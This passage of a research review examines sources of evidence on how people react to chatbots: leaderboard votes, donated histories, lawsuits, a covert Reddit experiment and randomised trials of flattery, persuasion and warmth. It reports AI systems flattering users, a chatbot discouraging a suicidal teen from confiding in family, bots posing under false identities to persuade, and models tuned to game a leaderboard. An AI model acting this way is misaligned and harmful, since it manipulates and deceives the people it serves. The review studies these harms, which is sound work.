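Companies value these votes, and in 2025 a dispute broke out over who was getting them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's contests, called battles, involving 243 models. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. It also found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

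The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site was showing Cohere's model less often than its rivals. LMArena runs the site, so it had an interest too, and its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings.

Part of the argument over data is about definitions. LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gives 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues report a similar figure, 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree on how much data open models received. This does not change the large shares that went to OpenAI and Google. LMArena says those shares are large because it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience,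 and the biggest companies tend to have several of them.

LMArena says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already said that they launched private versions to measure the benefit of private testing, and that Cohere had tested none privately before then.

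A company that picks the best score among equally good versions gains only from luck. With 3,000 votes per version, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions will on average score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points, which would correspond to beating an equal opponent 51.6% of the time, and the gain shrinks as new votes come in. LMArena also points out that a graph showing gains of more than 100 points was a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions.

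If the versions differ in quality as visitors see it, new votes won't remove the advantage, because visitors prefer the winning version. LMArena's operators wrote that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing", The Decoder reports. That view is reasonable if visitors' votes are a good guide to quality. OpenAI reportedly trained the sycophantic GPT-4o on choices of this kind, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

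In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the ordinary downloadable version to the site and publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles. Rules published in April 2026 require a company to confirm in writing that an unreleased model with a published score is identical to the one it plans to release (Arena, 2026).

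Singh and colleagues also tried to measure how much the data help developers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how visitors would vote. But the experiment does show that access to the Arena's prompts helps a developer prepare for similar prompts, which is enough to make unequal access a problem.

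Outside researchers get less data than the companies do. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) states that the site releases a fraction of the data it collects. Singh and colleagues could use a public set of 100,000 battles with their prompts, and records of another 1.9 million without them. The records without prompts show which model won, but not whether visitors were rewarding accuracy or charm.

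### Donated histories

Users can give researchers a long record of one person using an ordinary product, which neither WildChat nor the Arena has. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT data, then uploaded it to the researchers' own site. The resulting dataset has 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

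The files included a list of the replies each person had rated. Participants had to donate their conversations, for which they received $5, and could add the ratings for another dollar. This is a cheap way to get reactions and conversations from the same people, but it misses chats they had already deleted and doesn't show whether OpenAI had put them in an experiment.

Donors had longer conversations than even WildChat's heavy users. Karnam and colleagues required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met that requirement, and a random 300 of them averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the donors. People may talk longer in a product they have personalized than on a free research site that they know is recording them.

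The long record allowed Karnam and colleagues to study how ChatGPT steers conversations. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, mostly after the release of GPT-4o. The rise doesn't necessarily mean people became more compliant, because more suggestions or longer conversations give them more chances to follow one. Across the whole dataset, people followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. Tracking that rate over time would show whether people became more likely to follow each suggestion or only received more of them.

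The 300 donors were also far from typical. They were 61% male and mostly under 35, and the entry requirements excluded casual users. Survey researchers can weight a sample to match the public's age and sex, but they can't correct for unmeasured traits that may affect who donates.

If $\pi$ is the share of all users with some trait, $a$ the chance that such a person donates, and $b$ the chance that anyone else does, the share of donors with the trait is

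$$\pi_{\text{donors}} = \frac{a\,\pi}{a\,\pi + b\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 20% of users are lonely and 10% of them donate their data, while only 5% of other users do. A third of the donors will then be lonely. Recruiting ten times as many people wouldn't help, because the error comes from the ratio of the two donation rates.

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that some people who are willing to donate their data don't manage to, and that those who do may differ from those who don't. People who trusted researchers were more willing to donate and more likely to succeed. Companies also change the names and contents of their export files, so a donation tool that works one year may fail the next.

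Researchers can measure some of these differences by surveying all participants and then asking them to donate their data. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) did this with users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher wellbeing were less likely to donate, which could bias a study of wellbeing. The paper is inconsistent about whether heavier users were more or less likely to donate.

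It adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results from donors. The model can also account for unmeasured traits that affect both donation and wellbeing, but only under assumptions about those traits that the data can't confirm. It also needs survey answers from people who refused to donate, so a study that recruits only donors can't use it.

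Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 767 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific for records of the studies they had taken part in, and 425 agreed. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because all 767 had already donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study, so the comparison leaves out people who never donate.

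The study also shows how unusual Prolific's donors can be. The 408 people with usable records had completed an average of more than 1,700 studies each, and 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one. Their donated chats therefore contain survey questions, which few other people paste into a chatbot.

Linked records can still correct what people say about themselves. Only 11% of Prolific workers who were asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users had behaved like the donors, and nobody else had used AI, about 43% of those surveyed would have used it in a study. The donors had done many studies and so had more opportunities to use AI, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

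### Changing what users see

None of these sources assigns users to different versions of a product at random. A browser extension could do this without the company's help, because it can alter a page on the user's computer after the company has sent it. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment that used this approach to rerank posts in the social media feeds of consenting participants, who kept using their own accounts.

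Extensions for chatbots have mainly been used to copy conversations. ShareGPT, an early public collection, used one to gather chats that people chose to share. *The Rise of AI Companions* used another to export chat histories. That extension let participants remove sensitive passages and processed all data on their own computers.

An extension that altered replies could test claims that an exported history can't. Researchers could use it to remove flattery from the answers shown to a random half of participants, then check whether those participants asked more follow-up questions or came back less often. This is harder with chatbots than with feeds because, if the extension changes a reply only on the screen, the original stays in the model's record of the conversation. The user might then ask about a sentence that isn't in that record, or the model might refer to a compliment that the extension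 removed.

Researchers could avoid the mismatch by having the extension add an instruction to each message, such as a request not to flatter. The model would then write the altered reply itself, but the study would test the effect of the instruction, not of different training. Extensions also miss people who use a phone app or voice. If another company's model rewrites the replies, that company also receives participants' chats.

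### What lawsuits bring out

Lawsuits have made public some of the most detailed records of how people respond to chatbots. According to the Center for Humane Technology, filings in the Raine family's case against OpenAI show that Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it. They describe the chatbot as mentioning suicide six times as often as he did, discouraging him from talking to his family and continuing to engage with him as the warning signs grew clearer.

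A record like this shows what can happen over months, which a random sample of single chats would miss. But it reached a court because a boy had died. Other people may have had similar conversations without coming to harm, and others may have come to harm after different ones. Neither group appears in the filings, so the case can't show how common such exchanges are or how much they raise the risk. The lawyers also chose which passages to quote. Researchers should treat the record like a doctor's report of a single patient, which can be good reason to look for more cases.

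The copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI involves a very different record, ChatGPT logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the logs instead and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' works. A magistrate judge refused in November, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to hand over all 20 million. The court reasoned that even chats unrelated to the publishers' works could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers.

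Each log is a whole conversation, according to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, a French report on the ruling. Lee says the logs are 0.5% of those OpenAI had kept, but also that the company had kept tens of billions. These figures don't match, because 20 million is 0.5% of 4 billion. One may be a count of single replies rather than conversations.

Either way, the set is 80 times larger than each sample in Anthropic's pilot. Something that happens in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times, enough to study in detail. But OpenAI must first remove identifying details, and a protective order governs how the parties may use the logs. Researchers who aren't part of the case can't analyse them. The public will mostly see the few conversations that lawyers quote to support their arguments about copyright.

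The two sides now dispute whether the logs are complete. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy (AsiaOne, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI asked the judge to reject penalties that could stop it from relying on the 20 million chats (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the judge had not yet ruled on whether to decide the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

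### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich got natural reactions by not telling people about the experiment. They used the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

Over about four months, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. Comments tailored to the individual poster did best. The researchers claimed that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

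A delta is a better sign of how someone reacted than most, because the person has to say publicly that an argument changed their view. But the bots posted under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. A poster who conceded to a supposed trauma counsellor may have trusted the credentials rather than the argument, so the deltas don't isolate how well the AI argued.

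The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had written to them. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The moderators replied that people don't come to the forum "to be experimented upon". In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they also disputed the need for the study, noting that OpenAI had used the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

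Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the University of Zurich at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had warned the principal investigator. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university said that it was investigating and that the results wouldn't be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that supports outside study of technology companies, called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

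Companies also experiment on people who haven't specifically agreed to it, as Meta did when it trained a chatbot to earn hearts. Meta's users knew they were talking to a chatbot, but the people on r/ChangeMyView thought they were discussing their views, and sometimes painful subjects, with another person. The researchers haven't published the study in full, so outsiders can't check how they arrived at "three to six times", and the deception didn't produce a usable result.

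| Source | Reactions recorded | Main bias | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | What users type next | Heavy users, automated prompts and people drawn by free access | What do people ask for, and how do they word a complaint? |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs, with reasons for dislikes | Visitors trying out a 2022 chatbot, many of them to provoke it | Where do users and raters disagree? |
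| Chatbot Arena | Votes between two answers | Visitors who are testing models and judge on first reading | Which answer do visitors prefer on first reading? |
| Donated histories | What one person types over months, and thumbs if donated | Willing, paid and often heavy users | How does a person's use change over time? |
| Browser extensions that alter replies | Whatever users do after a randomly altered reply | Computer users willing to install research software | Does a particular change in replies cause a change in behaviour? |
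| Court filings | The conversations that lawyers quote | Selection by harm or by legal argument | Can this happen at all? |
| Zurich experiment | Deltas | One debating forum, and bots with false identities | Very little without published results |

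## Controlled studies with recruited participants

A controlled study can show how similar people react to different replies, because researchers control how the AI system behaves and randomly assign participants to different versions of it. Among the other sources open to outsiders, only browser extensions that alter replies can show this. In a controlled study, researchers can also add a comparison group that uses no AI and measure things that never appear in a chat, and participants agree to take part.

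*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a career-advice trial with most of these features. Participants answered short surveys for four days to establish a baseline. They spent the next four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or alone in an online journal, and took a final survey a month later. The people who talked to the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans. A log of these conversations would show people having doubts, but not whether they would have had as many without the agent. The trial doesn't show whether the agent harmed them, since a good adviser may talk someone out of a bad plan.

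### Flattery about people's own conflicts

Anthropic's study of disempowerment couldn't show how users who liked a worrying conversation would have rated a more careful answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in two experiments with participants recruited through Prolific.

In one study, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum, where users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. They imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or didn't. In the other study, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

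| Flattering version compared with critical version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the version that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in mood or in the kind of conflict explain this result.

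The effect on people's view of themselves was half as large for real conflicts as for imagined ones, and the effect on repair was a third as large. The preference for the flattering version hardly changed. The experiments also differed in other ways (one used a single reply, the other eight rounds of chat), but a researcher who had run only the experiment with imagined conflicts would have reported a much larger harm.

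Both versions in the live experiment took a side, one flattering participants and the other criticising them, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.04-point difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody assessed who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so if the critical version persuaded a blameless person to apologise, that would count as a good outcome.

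Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Another paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included a neutral option. After short chats with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

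The same paper reports that people who used a sycophantic AI over time became less satisfied with their real social contacts than people in the comparison group, although they spent about as much time with others. The researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Chat logs would not show how satisfied people were with their social contacts or how much time they spent with others.

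### Persuasion with money at stake

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, to account for changes that would happen without any attempt at persuasion.

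| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

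The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Length, speed and the number of claims changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

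Accuracy mattered much less. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, so training a model to produce that feeling would do little to reward accuracy. Participants whose partners made more false claims were also hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These results are a concern for debate as an alignment method, because it relies on human judges, although a debate opponent can point out false claims and nobody did so here.

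The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years, or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

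Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain, with a 95% interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The donations were real, but participants were giving away a pound the researchers had just given them, which is easier than giving away their own money.

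In September 2026, the team contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The team could no longer detect the effect on donations after about four and a half months. Most product ratings are collected straight after a chat, so they would have missed nearly all of this decline.

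Controlled studies can also have access problems. Hackenburg and colleagues released the data behind their results but only 24 example conversations, so other researchers can check the statistics but can't read most of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the study, doesn't allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model.

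### Weeks instead of minutes

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what happens when people return to a chatbot. They asked 2,028 adults, selected to match the UK census, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The AI was Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so the researchers could alter its internal workings to set how warm it was:

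$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. The steering vector $v$ is a fixed list of numbers that the researchers trained to produce relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user. The dose $\lambda$ ran from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it very warm. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as theirs at a dose of 0.28.

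In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A company that compared the versions after one chat would therefore measure nearly three times the advantage it would measure after a month.

Attachment, by contrast, was higher with warm versions. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The average was 6 points higher with warm versions, and the gap grew over the month. People who had used warm versions also wanted future AI companionship more than the others did. Most of these effects peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

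A month of warm conversation made no measurable difference to emotional health compared with cold conversation. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This narrow interval is good evidence that the average effect over a month was very small, but it is weak evidence about the few people who might have been helped or harmed a lot.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individuals. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter would do so by chance if wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. The p-value for this was 0.025 in a one-sided test,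 which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people, and the evidence was stronger.

At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The paper describes them as twice as likely to do so as a separate group who had only one conversation. But this figure is an odds ratio, which implies that about 28% of the other group said goodbye, so the rate after a month was about 1.6 times as high. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so they may have differed from the start.

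*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial by Google DeepMind, has a similar weakness. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of a survey about the participant's life, and a third had neither.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute changes in how close, competent and useful the AI seemed to participants mainly to repeated use, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. But every group had five conversations, so the trial can't isolate the effect of repeated use. Participants' perceptions may also have changed because they answered the same questions every day or because the topic changed. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomise the number of sessions.

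Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes advice.

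These figures are self-reported, and some people may have already intended to do what the AI advised. The trial's result on wellbeing is stronger because it has a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* found that the advice had no lasting benefit over casual conversation.

A chatbot designed to support wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, on students at several institutions and found that it helped them maintain positive moods. The analysis included everyone in the trial regardless of how much they used the app, so the result does not reflect only its most enthusiastic users. The null results from the two UK trials may therefore apply to general-purpose models but not to every AI system that people talk to about their lives.

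*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a trial that measured behaviour outside the chat every day. For seven weeks, participants used a nutrition chatbot on Telegram and logged their meals in a separate app, MyFitnessPal. The study enrolled 87 people, and 81 finished. Even with only two groups, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a change in habits. Better measures require more effort from participants, and a small team can seldom manage both good measures and a large sample.

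### Shared tools for live experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues had to build their own software to match participants with human and AI partners in real time. Two newer tools could spare other researchers much of that work.

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, that lets researchers set up live chats between people and AI models without programming. In a year of public use, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. The platform connects to Prolific for recruitment and payment, and it exports transcripts and survey answers together.

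*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform of the same name that keeps a whole experiment in one file, including the random assignment, the instructions to the AI and the surveys, so another laboratory can inspect the file and rerun the experiment. Research teams have used the platform in studies with 2,234 and 2,500 participants. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that maintains it, and they were still giving outside laboratories early access when they wrote the paper.

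Both tools reduce the cost of software, but researchers still have to pay participants. The tools connect to models through the interfaces that companies sell to developers, so a participant may talk to the same underlying model as a ChatGPT user, but without the saved memories or instructions that ChatGPT adds.

### Who the participants are

Studies of reliance, meaning how people use AI advice when making decisions, show how much a controlled setting can differ from real use. These studies test whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. A log may record that someone accepted an answer, but not what they would have decided without it. Most studies therefore ask participants to answer a question first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer.

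If the researchers know the right answer, they can calculate two rates. One is how often people who started with the wrong answer switch when the advice is right. The other is how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 80% of the time will get 80% of the final answers right. Their first rate will be 100% and their second will be zero. Researchers who measure only overall accuracy will miss that this person never rejects wrong advice.

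*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in this kind of detail. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and around 45% set tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise. About a third used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Twenty used the two-step procedure, which measures reliance well but also changes it. Few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may make them more careful with the reply.

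The review included only peer-reviewed studies with objective measures of over-reliance or under-reliance. Its findings don't apply directly to the trials of flattery, persuasion and companionship, which all used working models. But Cheng, Hackenburg, Akbulut and their colleagues all recruited participants for those trials through Prolific, so anything unusual about its workers could affect all three sets of results.

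Some of these workers may let a chatbot answer for them. Most of the donors studied by Sehgal and colleagues had done so at least once, but ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the 712,930 submissions in the donors' records. Five percent of the donors accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the rate among the rest was 0.4%.

At that level, the damage to a typical experiment should be small. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced a measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. If the loss is proportional, help with 1% of responses would reduce the effect to about 0.396, a change too small to detect in any study.

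Research on reactions to AI may be more exposed than average to AI-assisted responses. Among the assisted submissions, 55% contained AI-supplied answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes or preferences. Workers were more likely to get help if the task was longer or if they used ChatGPT heavily. Chatbot trials tend to be long and probably attract people who like chatbots. The 1% also excludes help from other AI services, which about three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month.

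Researchers seldom catch participants who use AI. Records showed that 60 of the AI-assisted submissions were for studies that had explicitly banned AI, and the workers were paid for all 60. Some teams take precautions, such as Hackenburg and colleagues, who disabled copying and pasting for everyone. On this evidence, the overwhelming majority of answers on Prolific still come from people, but those people take part in many studies and may react differently from someone who opens a chatbot because they need help.

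### People researchers can't easily recruit

Teenagers are largely missing from this research. Hackenburg and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 or over. Kirk and colleagues also studied adults, although they cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. Research on minors normally requires a parent's permission, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot may not want a parent to know. Requiring permission would therefore exclude some of the teenagers researchers most need to study, but a study without it would have trouble getting approval.

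Researchers try to avoid distressing adult participants, which limits what they can learn about distress. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts. They also told participants afterwards that the experiment had determined the AI's opinion of them, so it wasn't a real judgement. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. This protected the participants, but the trial can't show what an escalating model does to people over five days.

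Careful monitoring has a similar effect. If researchers step in when a participant seems to be in trouble, as they should, the trial will show less harm than the same chatbot might cause someone using it unmonitored at home.

Some harms are also too rare for studies of this size. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, only one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show them, and those participants were divided among five versions of the model.

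Researchers could recruit people at high risk through clinics, but they couldn't ethically assign half of the participants to a chatbot they expected to worsen their condition. An ethics board is more likely to approve a trial that compares the chatbot people already use with a version that should be safer.

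## Whether recruited and simulated users predict real ones

A substitute for real users can show the correct direction of an effect but not its correct size. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery shifted people's view of themselves twice as much when they imagined a conflict as when they discussed one of their own. A substitute can also rank models correctly even if its score for each one is inaccurate, which is enough for a developer who only has to pick the best. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions was useful for ranking because its scores tracked the live results of ten chatbot versions.

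A few research teams have compared recruited or simulated users with people who were using a product for their own reasons. More teams have compared simulated users with recruited participants, which is easier because both can do the same tasks.

### ChatGPT users and trial participants

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied emotional use of the chatbot. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million users' ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud, and compared randomly chosen voice users with people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. It also collected 4,076 responses to a short survey.

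*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other half, a randomised trial, in full. Participants received a ChatGPT account and $100 for using it at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. It randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups with about 109 finishers each. OpenAI recruited participants instead of running an A/B test partly because it believed users should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional wellbeing.

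The two halves gave similar results for heavy use. In the product, most heavy voice users rarely triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, the people who talked longest ended up more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and saw less of other people. Both results are correlations. The trial randomised voice and topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so it is hardly better than product data at showing that long use causes dependence. People who began the trial with fewer social contacts also talked slightly longer, so a lack of social contact may cause some of the longer use.

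The study's product data and its trial gave different results for voice. In an early sample of 398,707 product conversations, most classifiers found emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text. The trial found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional, and the chatbot showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice. The researchers' explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. An analyst with only the logs might have attributed the difference to voice itself.

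The trial even linked voice to better outcomes. Among people who talked for equally long, those with the engaging voice scored about a tenth of a point lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence. Random assignment doesn't fully protect this comparison, because the engaging voice also made people talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). At six minutes a day, the comparison is therefore between unusually keen text users and average users of the engaging voice, which could make voice look better than it is. The team also didn't measure dependence until after a week of use, so it could have missed an effect that appeared in the first few days.

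The trial alone would have provided little evidence about heavy users, the people OpenAI was most worried about. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. The top tenth of participants by usage was 98 people, or about 11 per group. OpenAI could find thousands of heavy users in its logs, but it couldn't tell from the logs whether someone's growing attachment came from the model or from events in their life.

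Neither half included people who used no chatbot. Trial participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers also can't tell whether the trial's effect sizes are accurate, because the two halves never measured the same effect in the same units.

### Programmers in their own editors

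Developers often choose coding models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic marking. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benchmarks rank models as programmers do. A free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code offered people two continuations of their code as they worked, each from a different one of ten models. Accepting a continuation counted as a vote for its model. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes.

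To compare two rankings, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Ranking compared with programmers' votes | Rank correlation |
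|---|---|
| Three coding benchmarks | 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |

When ten models are ranked twice, a correlation of 0.62 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 2.5 places. If one ranking were random, they would differ by about 4, and the benchmarks did no better. With only ten models, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.62, and roughly −0.7 to 0.5 for the correlation of −0.15. Several models were also nearly tied in the votes, so small errors could reorder them.

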